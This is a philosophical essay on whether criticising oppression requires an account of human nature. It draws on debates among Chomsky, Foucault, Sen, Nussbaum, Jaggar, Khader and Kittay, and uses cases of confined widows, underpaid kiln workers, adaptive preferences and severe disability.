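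In *Burdened Virtues* (2005), Tessman uses an ethics of flourishing to think about oppression, but according to Harvey she seems to reject any attempt to support that ethics with an account of human nature. Harvey objects that such an ethics appears to need an account of the kind of thing that is supposed to flourish. The objection is fair, because a critic who says oppression is bad because it stops people flourishing must also say what it stops them from doing or being, and why that matters in a human life.

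### The premise that condemns the custom

Thompson's rule gives a strange result if we apply it to Metha Bai directly. Human beings provide for their young children, she isn't able to, and so she is defective. That finds fault with the wrong person. A neo-Aristotelian would compare her with a plant that has turned pale in a cupboard. The plant is in poor condition, which shows that plants of its kind need light, but whoever shut it in there is to blame. The life form can show in this way that confinement harms her. To find fault with her relatives, the argument has to be about how they reason:

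1. Human beings give more weight to a woman's need to earn her living than to her family's honour.
2. Metha Bai's relatives don't.
3. So their practical reasoning is defective in that respect.

Premise 2 is true, and the rule lets us infer the conclusion from the two premises, so the verdict depends on premise 1. Premise 1 has the same form as "The domestic cat has four legs", and like that sentence it could be true even if many individuals were exceptions. But the relatives have a rival premise of the same form, that human beings guard their family's honour at any cost. We can't use fieldwork to decide between the rival premises. Thompson would say that we know premise 1 from the inside, but the relatives could say the same about their premise.

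Since premise 1 is about human beings, critics can ask the relatives to apply their rival view to themselves. A man who would not let his children starve to protect his brother's honour doesn't really believe that honour comes before everything. If he would let them starve, his view is consistent, and the neo-Aristotelian can call him wrong about human life but can't prove it to him.

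## Criticising injustice without a theory of human nature

A neo-Aristotelian and Metha Bai's relatives can argue indefinitely about what human beings are like without either side giving way. Some philosophers think her defenders should not have entered that argument. They hold that a critic can object to the custom without saying what a human being is, and that it is safer not to try, because people in power have so often supplied the descriptions of human nature.

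The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Michel Foucault disagreed about whether criticising injustice requires a theory of human nature in a debate at the Eindhoven University of Technology in November 1971. The published text differs in places from the recording because Foucault edited it before publication, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Chomsky-Foucault Debate on Power vs Justice (1971)* (2024). In the transcript on chomsky.info, Chomsky begins by claiming that human nature includes a need for creative work free of arbitrary limits from coercive institutions. He concludes that a decent society should give this need as much room as possible, and he favours workers' councils over private capital and state control.

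The need alone doesn't support that conclusion. Many people also seem to need to outrank their neighbours, and few think a decent society should maximise their chances of doing so. But Chomsky also holds, independently of his claim about creativity, that any form of coercion needs a justification, such as survival or defence against some horrible fate, and that people should get rid of it if it has none. Metha Bai could use this principle against her relatives whether or not she felt any creative urge.

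Foucault replied that anyone who describes a human nature that society has repressed is likely to describe it in terms borrowed from that society. His example was the socialists of around 1900, who said that capitalism had alienated people from their nature and who dreamed of setting that nature free. But the liberated human being they imagined had a bourgeois family, sexuality and taste in art, and Foucault thought the Soviet Union had built a society on this model. He preferred to expose the political power at work in institutions that look neutral, such as the family, universities and medicine.

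Chomsky admitted that his concept of human nature was "partially socially conditioned", but he thought people who want to change a society need some idea of where they are going. They have to act on partial knowledge, as he did when he joined in civil disobedience against the Vietnam War. He knew that civil disobedience might help bring fascism to the United States, but also what American power would do to Indochina if nobody resisted.

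Some of Chomsky's later remarks strengthen Foucault's worry. He said he had never seen a child who didn't want to build something out of blocks, and he supposed that adults lose this urge because schools and other oppressive institutions drive it out of them. On that theory, an adult who would rather take orders only shows the effect of schooling and doesn't count against the creative urge. Chomsky also attributed the urge to any human being "not physically or mentally deformed", which excludes some people from a claim that was meant to cover everyone.

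Foucault's conclusion seems too strong. He said that ideas of justice and human nature were formed within our civilisation and belong to its class system, so nobody can use them to justify overthrowing the foundations of our society. But an idea's origin doesn't settle what people can use it to condemn. Abolitionists, for example, took much of their case against slavery from the same Bible that slaveholders read.

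Foucault also had trouble doing without such ideas. He said that workers fight the ruling class because they want to take power, not because their war is just. Chomsky answered that he wouldn't want them to win if the result was a terrorist police state. When Foucault said that the workers would be abolishing class power, Chomsky pointed out that this was a justification. The political theorist Nancy Fraser later asked why, on Foucault's account, anyone should prefer struggle to submission. Foucault could use his method to show Metha Bai that her family is an institution with power over her, but she probably knows that already.

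Answering Fraser's question requires a moral premise, but not obviously an account of human nature. Chomsky thought justice must ultimately rest on "fundamental human qualities", but he said he would be in trouble if pressed, because he couldn't sketch out how.

### Whom the universals describe

Some feminists have a more specific reason for suspicion, which Antony discussed. They argue that privileged people usually write the descriptions of human nature and get to "ennoble" their own traits. In *From Human Nature to Moral Philosophy*, Mariam Thalos attributes this argument to "certain feminists" without endorsing it. She looks for a middle way between giving up the idea of human nature and trusting it.

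She does describe how such ennobling worked. Aristotle and Kant held that women share human nature but are by nature unable to realise it fully. This made free upper-class men the true examples of human nature and everyone else a flawed copy.

American judges were still reasoning in a similar way in 1873, when the US Supreme Court let Illinois keep Myra Bradwell out of the legal profession. Justice Joseph Bradley agreed with the result and wrote that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made them unfit for many occupations. Bradwell had passed the bar examination and ran a successful legal newspaper, so she did not seem timid. But Bradley held that the law must follow the general rule and not the exceptions, and he counted unmarried women among the exceptions. No number of exceptions could refute his claim about women, just as none could refute "the cat has four legs".

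Elizabeth Spelman turned the suspicion on feminists in *Inessential Woman* (1988). When Aristotle says that a free man rules a woman differently from a slave, he has a free man's wife in mind, and he counts slave women among the slaves. Spelman argued that feminists who wrote about Aristotle's view of women had therefore described only his view of free women. She thought much feminist theory made the same mistake, taking white middle-class women as the standard and treating other women's race or class as something added on.

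Judith Butler went further in *Gender Trouble* (1990), arguing that the category of women, on whose behalf feminists speak, is partly a product of the power they oppose. Butler later wrote that identity categories are never merely descriptive and always exclude someone. If this is true of "human being", there can't be a thin account, because every definition would set a standard that people have to meet. That is plausible for definitions that mention reason or language, but less plausible for a definition by ancestry, since no one can be better or worse at having human parents. Butler didn't reject every universal, and came to value "universality" in human rights work as a term whose content people should keep open.

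Spelman and Butler give good reasons to check who is missing from any account of human nature. But someone who complains that an account of women leaves out slave women assumes that slave women count for as much as free women. Although that would have been a large moral assumption in Athens, it does not describe what women, or human beings, are like.

Thalos has her own reason for not relying on such descriptions. She argues that if natural selection explains behaviour, men and women, or people of different social classes, would probably have evolved different behaviour, because they have had to solve different problems in order to reproduce. Scientists who explain behaviour this way often say instead that human nature is universal. She concludes that there is no human nature as far as behaviour is concerned, though there are still agents who can act. If she is right, anyone who bases equality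 on shared behaviour has to answer Hull's question of why people must be the same to have rights.

### Sen's open list

Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach might seem to suit someone who distrusts accounts of human nature, because he has never adopted a list like Nussbaum's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks no list is complete because people should always be able to revise it. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) attributes his refusal to his respect for democratic deliberation. He wants people to settle the matter for themselves, and suggests that endorsing a set of central entitlements in international debate would inhibit democracy.

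In a short 2004 article, Sen said he had no objection to listing capabilities, only to a single canonical list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He thought the right list depends on its purpose and on circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but the internet has since made it important for people to be able to communicate across the country.

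Nussbaum argues that an appeal to freedom is too vague, and she supports this with cases in which freedoms conflict. Landowners' freedom to keep their land gets in the way of land reform, and rich donors' freedom to fund campaigns makes other people's votes worth less. In most societies, husbands have regarded sex with an unwilling wife as their prerogative. Metha Bai's relatives could likewise call the custom an exercise of their freedom to run their own household. A government has to decide which of these freedoms to protect, and the word "freedom" doesn't help it decide.

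At a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, just as male strength is good although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum argues that some freedoms are unjust by definition, and she seems clearly right. It is hard to think of a good use for the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty.

She also denies that the strength of people's wishes can show which freedoms matter. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote. She still thinks a just society owes people the right to vote but not the freedom to ride without a helmet.

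A defender of Sen could let each country draw up its own list. Nussbaum agrees that legislatures and courts should work out the details, and she doesn't think her list justifies sanctions or invasion, except in response to very grave crimes. But a moral claim can be justified long before most people accept it, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's were. In her view, telling a country that it ought to educate its girls is part of public discussion.

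This is a good answer to the charge that a list inhibits democracy, provided a philosopher's list has no more authority than anyone else's contribution. Nussbaum calls her own list open-ended, so her view is closer to Sen's than it sounds. They would differ if a fair discussion came to a bad conclusion. Nussbaum mentions that India reserves a third of the seats on village councils for women. Suppose Metha Bai's council fills those seats, hears everyone and votes to keep widows indoors. Anyone who thinks the vote still wrongs the widows is judging it by some standard other than the procedure.

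### Jaggar on who decides

If Nussbaum's list is one contribution to a public discussion, she has to give other people a reason to accept it. Alison Jaggar argues in *Thinking about Justice in the Unjust Meantime* (2019) that Nussbaum hasn't. In 1983 Jaggar proposed an ideal society without gender or class, but she now stresses that living under injustice can distort people's ideas about justice.

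Jaggar finds four methods in Nussbaum's work. One is to refine the beliefs about human life that people have held in many times and places, which Nussbaum says largely converge. Jaggar reports that Brooke Ackerly finds it implausible that every society has shared even a vague idea of the good. Ackerly also objects that many of people's deepest beliefs are racist or otherwise discriminatory, and that nothing in the method stops a philosopher from reading the evidence in light of her own views. Another method relies on the stories of two poor Indian women, Vasanti and Jayamma. Susan Okin complained that Nussbaum lets her own voice dominate when she interprets these stories.

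The other two methods use people's desires and intuitions, excluding those Nussbaum considers corrupt, mistaken or naive. Jaggar says that Nussbaum seems to count a desire as informed only if it is for something on the list, and to test intuitions in the same way. If so, no desire or intuition could count as evidence against the list. A widow's desire to work would support it, but a desire to stay at home would be dismissed as unreliable. Jaggar calls these methods claims to privileged moral authority.

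The objection is serious if Nussbaum discounts a desire only because of its content, but she could have other reasons. A widow may say that she is satisfied because her family is listening, or because she has never heard of a widow who earned her own living. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes conditions under which desires carry more weight, such as freedom from intimidation and the chance to learn about the world. She could apply these conditions before she knows what people will say and then accept their answers, even if that meant removing an item from her list. Giving every opinion equal weight would be a mistake, however, because the relatives' views about widows would then count as evidence for the custom.

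Jaggar is equally critical of Rawls. In his thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in the society they are designing. Jaggar says their discussion amounts to a monologue by Rawls, since they all reason alike and want the same things. Discourse ethicists, who follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, want real people to reason with one another instead of having a philosopher imagine the discussion. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* argues that Nussbaum's own justifications fail to meet Jaggar's criteria, and proposes that a version of discourse ethics could justify the capabilities instead, in which case the list might survive the criticism of how she arrived at it.

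*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) tries to solve a related problem that Iris van Domselaar raised. Nussbaum presents the general list as objectively right, but she wants citizens to fill in its details through an overlapping consensus that favours no religious or philosophical doctrine. If citizens disagree about whether a practice respects human dignity, a majority vote would show only what most people think, and relying on the true doctrine would violate neutrality.

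The article proposes that participants contribute any moral principles they like, on two conditions. Nobody's principles may have more weight than anyone else's, and people must revise or remove principles that contradict one another. If the relatives contribute "a widow must not work outside the home" and Metha Bai contributes "a widow may work where she likes", one of the two has to change, but logic doesn't determine which. Even before that, the relatives would object to giving her principle as much weight as theirs.

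### What a fair procedure takes for granted

Anyone who relies on a fair procedure has to explain where the equality of its participants comes from, and whether it depends on an unstated view of what human beings need. The procedure clearly depends on some facts about people. To have an equal voice on the village council, Metha Bai must be able to leave the house, speak without expecting a beating, and eat without the help of the people she is speaking against. Several items on Nussbaum's list are therefore conditions of a fair discussion, because hungry and frightened people can't argue freely. These are thin facts about what an equal voice requires, and they don't establish that she should have one.

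A procedure can also depend on a misleading picture of the people who take part. Nussbaum objects that social contract theorists imagine the parties as free, equal and independent. But everyone begins life as a helpless infant, and many people become dependent again in old age. Women do most of the caring, often without anyone recognising it as work. Rawls knew that people need care but thought society could deal with the more difficult cases after settling the basic principles. Okin adds a criticism, also discussed by Jaggar, that Rawls's parties represent households and that he assumes each household is just. One of Metha Bai's relatives might then speak for her, and the custom would never come up.

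Nussbaum concludes that a theory of justice should be explicit that human beings are needy as well as capable. A proceduralist would rather bring carers and widows into the discussion. That would correct many errors, but babies can't take part, so somebody else has to decide what they need.

Sen doesn't avoid claims about human beings either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he sees strong connections between his approach and Aristotle's account of human flourishing, and he often cites Adam Smith on relative poverty. Smith observed that a British labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. What people need to avoid shame varies from place to place, but the example has little force unless being able to avoid it matters to people nearly everywhere.

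Freedom from domination looks more promising. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never use it. Suppose Metha Bai's relatives relent and let her take a job. She would still be under their power, because they could change their minds tomorrow, and a critic can say this without any list of human goods. But parents also have power over toddlers. Pettit distinguishes acceptable power from domination partly by whether the people who hold power are forced to take account of the interests of those under them. An adult can say what her interests are, but a toddler can't, so judging parents' power requires some view of what is good for small children.

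Defenders of fair procedures can accept all this and still say that equality itself is a political commitment that doesn't rest on an account of human nature. Each juror has one vote, although nobody believes that jurors are equally wise or needs a theory of what jurors are. The rule lets people settle a question when none of them has authority over the others.

Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, argues that Nussbaum's own theory rests on a commitment of this kind. He doubts that she can derive liberal principles from how people understand themselves, or from a search for necessary features of human life. An overlapping consensus may yield them, but only if it relies on an idea of dignity that already includes a strong view of human equality. Katzer concludes that the principles come mainly from a moral standpoint, not from considerations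 about the human good. If he is right, a critic could adopt Nussbaum's moral standpoint without her account of human nature.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every critic of injustice must have a hidden thick account. "No adult is born with authority over another" is a moral claim, but it isn't a view about what matters in a human life, and a hermit could accept it as readily as a politician. Much as Chomsky's principle does, it also requires Metha Bai's relatives to show what entitles them to confine her, rather than assume that her being a widow is enough.

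The commitment doesn't settle how good their justification has to be. Suppose the village also forbids her to leave a cart in front of the temple. That is coercion too, and convenience may be reason enough for it, but it would be a terrible reason for keeping her from earning her food. Equality alone can't explain the difference, since both rules might apply to everybody, so the critic has to say that earning a living matters more in a person's life than where one leaves a cart. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and it takes no theory of human nature to see it, but people build thick accounts from judgements of this sort.

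Calling equality a political commitment also doesn't explain why anyone should make it. Metha Bai's relatives are committed to family honour, and they could call that commitment political too.

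## Whether people who accept their deprivation are wronged

Critics who defend Metha Bai can appeal to her own wishes, because she agrees with them. Her relatives could point instead to the second widow, who doesn't want to go out, and say that she isn't complaining. A critic who relies only on people's own wishes has no answer to this, so the second widow's case is a hard test of whether criticism needs a thick account of human nature.

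Her wish to stay in may be an adaptive preference. Restricted options shape such a preference, leading a deprived person to accept or want the deprivation.

### How people come to want less

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compared such preferences to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox doesn't set out to change his mind, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) writes that this may happen to people because they are used to inequality, don't know that things could be different, have given up hope, or think the arrangement is legitimate. Wanting only what seems possible saves them from constant disappointment, and small mercies give them real pleasure. Anyone who measures these people's welfare by happiness or satisfied desires will therefore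 find little wrong.

Some writers on India claimed that a typical rural woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing her family's. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in such a society. Sen replies that being ill or underfed is bad for a woman even if she has no opinion about it, and that her perceptions can change quickly once she takes a job outside the home or people start to treat gender as a political issue. He adds that inequalities often survive because the people they deprive come to support them.

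Adaptation can also make deprivation worse. Sen describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, since its members gain by living together but have to divide the gains. He argues that a woman tends to get a worse deal if she attaches less value to her own well-being, or if she would fare worse if the household broke up. So one woman may accept less food because she thinks she needs less, and another because she has nowhere else to go. The two may behave the same way, although only the first has adapted.

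### The widows of Singur

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) give the full results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen compared how widows and widowers rated their health, and class notes from Pomona College quote Nussbaum's summary of his figures. Among the widowers, 45.6 percent called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 percent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

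If these widows were at least as ill as the widowers, the gap is striking. But the percentages record only what people said, and in Nussbaum's summary the claim about the widows' real condition is based on how widows in general lived. Age may explain part of the gap. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that about 55 percent of Indian women over sixty are widowed, compared with about 15 percent of men that age, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. Women therefore tend to be younger when they lose their spouses, and younger people usually have fewer ailments.

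A result of exactly zero also raises doubts about how the interviewers put the question. Relatives may have been listening. They may even have answered for the widows. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap say in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) that this can happen in household health surveys. In the Pomona College notes, a student suggests that women in such examples have other priorities and aren't mistaken about their needs.

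Sen later supported his interpretation by comparing Indian states. Kerala has India's highest literacy and longevity, and by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and clinics are very poor, has one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans report even higher rates of the same illnesses than Keralans do. Sen concludes that people who have education and doctors are better at noticing when something is wrong with them.

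Most comparisons between individuals find that deprived people report more illness than others, not less. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2009 study by Subramanian and others, in which Indians with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report sickness in the previous fifteen days. Their own analysis of a 2014 national survey also finds that people of lower status report more illness. In a study of Kerala, however, the highest-spending group was 41 percent more likely to report illness than the lowest. Poor people could report more illness than rich people and still report less than they have, so none of this refutes Sen. But it does show that deprivation doesn't reliably stop people from reporting illness, and the Singur figures are too weak to support a general claim that it does.

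### Jayamma's wages

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes talking with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, as if in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

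Another woman, Vasanti, stayed in an abusive marriage for years, apparently because she thought abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong, and she didn't spend time wishing for anything else. Yet Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity, so she did not accept everything people did to her.

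Jayamma's wages are a good test of the positions in this debate because her complaint, if she has one, isn't mainly about hunger or violence.

| Position | Does the kiln wrong Jayamma? | Premise that yields the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific accounts | They give no verdict, though they can show whether the work injures her. | A critic has to add a moral premise. |
| Nussbaum's list | Yes. | Everyone is entitled to the chance to work on equal terms, whether or not she wants it. |
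| Mikkola's interests | Probably. | Nothing justifies setting back her interest in an income, and paying her less for heavier work treats her as worth less. |
| The human life form | Yes, if the premise is true. | Human beings reward people for the work they do, whatever their sex. |
| Public reasoning | It depends on what a fair discussion would conclude. | People must be able to defend an arrangement to one another as equals. |

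Jayamma's contentment makes no difference to the first four rows, because a heavy load strains the back even of someone who doesn't mind carrying it. Mikkola's verdict is only probable, because the kiln's owner could say that Jayamma earned enough to live on and so he didn't set back any welfare interest. If human beings resent unfair treatment and Jayamma doesn't, Thompson's rule also implies that she is defective, as it did with Metha Bai.

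Acceptance matters more to public reasoning because Jayamma is one of the people whose opinion counts. If she told a village meeting that the wages were fine, the discussion might end there. Wells (2013) connects Sen's treatment of adaptive preferences with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter. Such an onlooker could ask the owner why heavier work earns less, and the owner could not answer just by saying that Jayamma doesn't mind.

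People who accept low pay are sometimes not wronged by it. If Jayamma, a kiln worker, had offered to help a friend's business by working for less, the friend would not be wronging her, because people can waive their claims. But a person can waive a claim only if she knows she could insist on it. Jayamma put up with low pay because she thought nothing could change, so she waived nothing. A critic can therefore condemn the kiln on the modest principle that employers should treat workers equally unless they have a good reason not to. This doesn't require a thick account of human nature, or any claim that Jayamma's preferences are distorted.

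An appeal to equality helps the critic less in Andhra Pradesh if the whole village drank the same dirty water. The critic then has to say that clean water matters enough for a government to owe it to people, which hardly anyone would deny. The second widow is a harder case. Suppose she is healthy, knows that other widows work, and thinks the custom is right. A critic can object that the custom binds widows and not widowers. But to say that she is also missing something important, and would be even if the custom bound widowers too, the critic needs a view of what her life lacks. That view would be at least the beginning of a thick account.

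### Which adaptations should worry us

Critics also rely on values when they decide which preferences to distrust. People often adapt their preferences to their options. A runner with bad knees takes up swimming and stops missing the track, and nobody distrusts her new preference.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to identify faulty desires without relying on values. He proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person reflects repeatedly on the available facts, without the influence of prestige, rewards, punishments or evaluative language from other people. He considered a desire irrational if it couldn't survive this process. Brandt expected the process to remove desires that come from false beliefs, atypical examples, cultural prejudice or early deprivation. His example of early deprivation was a rich man who had grown up fatherless in the Depression and still ate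 stale bread to save for his old age.

Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that this man's desire to save is exaggerated without a view about how much money matters. She also points out that a child whom no culture had taught might have no prejudice against garbage collectors, but also no aversion to cruelty. Even the rule against intimidation reflects a belief in independence. Her objections are convincing, although Brandt's test still works for plain factual errors. A nurse would not need a theory of the good life to tell the women in Andhra Pradesh that they were malnourished.

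Nussbaum starts from her list and gives people's desires a limited role in supporting it. She wants to avoid two extremes. Subjective welfarists count all existing preferences equally, which implies that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them. Platonists, as Nussbaum uses the word, think that what people want has no bearing on what is good, so they would have to ignore that the women in Andhra Pradesh like the changes and wouldn't go back.

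### Khader's minimal standard

The philosopher Serene Khader starts from a much less detailed standard in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, roughly, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it meets three conditions:

- It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
- There is reason to think she would change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

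The runner's preference fails the first condition, since swimming is perfectly good for her. A rich man who takes up dangerous fasting may fail the second. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from many cultures can accept it and fill in the details themselves. She also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. They may have adapted in one part of their lives but not in others, as Jayamma seems to have done. A development worker who suspects that a woman has an adaptive preference should therefore deliberate with her about it, and be ready to find that the suspicion was wrong.

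Khader's account is still thick, because a value judgement decides what counts as basic flourishing, but it contains fewer such judgements than Nussbaum's list. It works well for the women in Andhra Pradesh, since almost any view of flourishing includes food and clean water. Jayamma's acceptance of low wages is harder to classify. It may count as adaptive if basic flourishing includes fair pay, but many people who agree that everyone needs food will reject that standard. If basic flourishing doesn't include fair pay, the account doesn't apply to her wages. Khader can leave the question to deliberation, but the participants will have the same disagreement.

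The third condition is the most useful part of the account because it can turn out to be false. Jaggar complained that no desire seemed able to count as evidence against Nussbaum's list. If the second widow meets widows who work, gets a real job offer and still prefers to stay at home, that counts against calling her preference adaptive. Khader's account is therefore a workable guide for someone who runs an aid programme and has to decide what to offer and whom to consult. It doesn't settle whether anyone has wronged the people the programme serves, since people can also come to want less because of a drought that is no one's fault.

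### Disrespect and sensible bargains

Critics often accuse feminists who question women's contentment of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concedes that her list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. She says that aiming only at opportunities answers the charge of paternalism "to some extent". Her idea of choice emphasises critical reflection, which many people don't practise. The Pomona College notes identify another drawback of leaving the choice to people. If their preferences really are malformed, they will use their new freedom to act on them, and the original problem will remain.

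The charge of disrespect is weak against someone who criticises only the kiln owner's conduct, since the critic may still think that Jayamma runs her own life admirably. It is much stronger against someone who tells the second widow that her contentment is a symptom. Khader can answer that deliberation takes the widow's reasons seriously. That is a good answer if the widow can change the outsider's mind, but if the outsider controls a grant, the widow may say whatever the outsider seems to want to hear.

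Outsiders may also mistake a sensible bargain for a damaged preference. Jayamma may have kept quiet because she could lose the job for complaining. The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that many supposed victims of adaptive preference are making the best of bad options and would take better ones if they could. If so, a theory that measures welfare by preferences can already explain why they are badly off. In *Humanity, Virtue, Justice*, Bessey (2015) calls this view "transworld preferentism" and argues against it.

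Baber is right that a worker who would accept a raise doesn't prefer low pay. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit the theory less easily, because they don't seem to have wanted the changes before the programme came. Baber could say that the women would have wanted the changes if they had known more and had better options. But someone then has to decide which improvements in knowledge and options to imagine, which raises the problem Brandt couldn't solve.

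Mistaking a bargain for adaptation can do harm. If Jayamma already knows that her pay is unfair, a course on women's rights will insult her and might get her sacked. Another employer would help her more. But her bargain doesn't absolve her current employer, just as a victim's sensible decision to hand over a wallet doesn't absolve an armed robber.

### Evidence of adaptation

Sen's distinction between undervaluing oneself and having nowhere to go suggests that we could tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. If Jayamma keeps quiet to protect her job, we would expect her to start complaining once the job is secure, even if nobody mentions rights to her. If she can't imagine anything different, security alone will change little, but meeting women who earn equal pay might change a lot. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made videos with the Indian women's organisation SEWA,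 described the effect of such examples in 1992. Nussbaum quotes her as saying that poor women who watched other poor women doing health work concluded that they could learn it too. If Jayamma had both security and examples and still turned down equal pay offered to her in private, she would probably be endorsing the arrangement.

Researchers can also compare what a woman says in front of her family with what she tells people she trusts or does in secret. Nussbaum reports that these often differ. In health surveys, doctors could examine the respondents, and researchers could ask everyone to rate the same imaginary patient. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this kind of vignette as an aid to interpreting self-reports. If widows rated a feverish patient as healthy more often than widowers of the same age did, that would suggest they also apply a lower standard to their own health.

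The women in Andhra Pradesh have lived both ways and wouldn't go back, which is better evidence than either opinion alone. It isn't conclusive, because the programme taught them what to want as well as what they could have. When they all gave the same answer together, they may have been repeating what they were taught rather than saying what they believed. People also adapt to improvements. It would help to know whether the women still protected their food from flies years after the programme had ended, when no official was there to approve.

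Such evidence can show what people would want, but it can't show whether it matters that they have a choice. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. He wakes up and is glad to stay. His preference is genuine, but he can't leave. If the second widow would stay at home under any conditions, her position is much like his, and whether the custom wrongs her depends on whether being able to leave matters for someone who would never leave.

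## Whether one account can cover everyone: disability and culture

The second widow would never leave the house, so her own wishes can't explain why she should be able to. A critic who thinks it matters anyway has to appeal to a claim about human beings in general, which can be wrong about some of them. Some people will never be able to plan a life or choose a job, even with help. An account that makes such choices essential to a human life may rank these people below everyone else. Other people grew up where choosing for oneself counts for less, and for them the account may only reflect what its author's society admires.

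### One list for Sesha and everyone else

Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) tries to answer the first worry. As Silvers and Stein (2007) explain in *Disability and the Social Contract*, Nussbaum argues that social contract theories exclude disabled people, along with animals and poor countries, and that her capabilities approach can include them.

In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum had already set out the problem using two real people. Jamie Bérubé has Down syndrome and will probably be able to hold some kind of job. Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, has cerebral palsy and a severe cognitive disability, and she can't talk, walk unaided or wash and dress herself. If society is a bargain for mutual advantage, neither has much to offer, since neither will repay the cost of their care. Rawls also thinks of citizens as having a sense of justice and the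 ability to form their own view of the good, and Sesha has neither. Nussbaum thinks Rawls turns disabled people's needs into a matter of charity by postponing such cases.

One might reply that self-interested bargainers would insure themselves against disability, since anyone can have an accident. But Nussbaum thinks it would be arbitrary to cover temporary disabilities and leave out lifelong ones. Someone paralysed in an accident at twenty has more in common with someone who has never walked than with someone who spends a week in bed.

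Nussbaum's alternative is a species norm, a standard for what a human life should include. It entitles Sesha to the same ten capabilities as anyone else, up to the same threshold, though a guardian may have to exercise some of them on her behalf. Nussbaum thinks doctors should cure Sesha's condition if they could. She regards Sesha's permanent lack of some capabilities as a misfortune, not as part of a different way of flourishing.

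Lecture notes titled *Martha Nussbaum* argue for judging Sesha by abilities she can't develop, rather than comparing her with an animal whose abilities are closer to hers. The reason is that she will flourish, or fail to, in a human community. A chimpanzee that never learns a language can live well among other chimpanzees, but Sesha has no such community to join, so being without language harms her far more.

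Nussbaum also has a practical reason for refusing to write a shorter list for disabled people. Glackin (2015), in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, quotes her warning that a separate list would be "an easy way of getting off the hook", because officials could assume from the start that an expensive goal was out of reach. For example, if a school assumes that children with Down syndrome will never read, it will not find out which of them can.

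This is a good reason to give governments a single set of goals, but it doesn't follow that people who fall short of them lead less human lives.

### Kittay's objection

Eva Kittay thinks Nussbaum's list of capabilities works well as a set of entitlements but poorly as a basis for dignity. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, she describes how a carer once wheeled her daughter Sesha, then 32 and wrapped in a towel, out of the bathroom of her group home. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity, since residents and staff might see her in the corridor, and converted an equipment room further back in the home into a more private bedroom for her.

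Kittay admired the decision but was puzzled by it. Other people wash, dress and lift Sesha every day, and she may not have minded the corridor. If dignity depends on being able to choose, perhaps the director was protecting something Sesha didn't have.

One answer is that Sesha shares in the dignity of a species that could produce the Book of Kells. Kittay calls this group dignity, and it could forbid degrading any human being. But she wants equal dignity for Sesha, her daughter. Equal dignity belongs to each person in her own right and obliges others to help her live well as well as not degrade her.

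Nussbaum seems to deny that Kittay's daughter, Sesha, can live a fully human life. In 2002 Nussbaum wrote that some activities are so fundamental that a life with no possibility of doing them, at any level, is not fully human, and she allows no trade-offs between capabilities. Sesha will never take part in politics or reason about how to live. On Kittay's reading, this places Sesha outside the norm whatever anyone does for her, and Nussbaum can only call her life tragic. Kittay once saw it that way herself, but she now says that Sesha has a good life, full of love, laughter and music, and that the tragedy is society's failure to include people like her.

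Part of this disagreement is about how well Sesha's life goes, and Nussbaum has a case here. Sesha can't tell anyone where it hurts, which is bad for her however much she enjoys music. Saying so need not lower her standing, just as a doctor who calls a patient incurable doesn't imply that the patient deserves less care. But Nussbaum uses the same list to say what people should have and to judge whose life is fully human, and the second use invites the ranking that Kittay fears.

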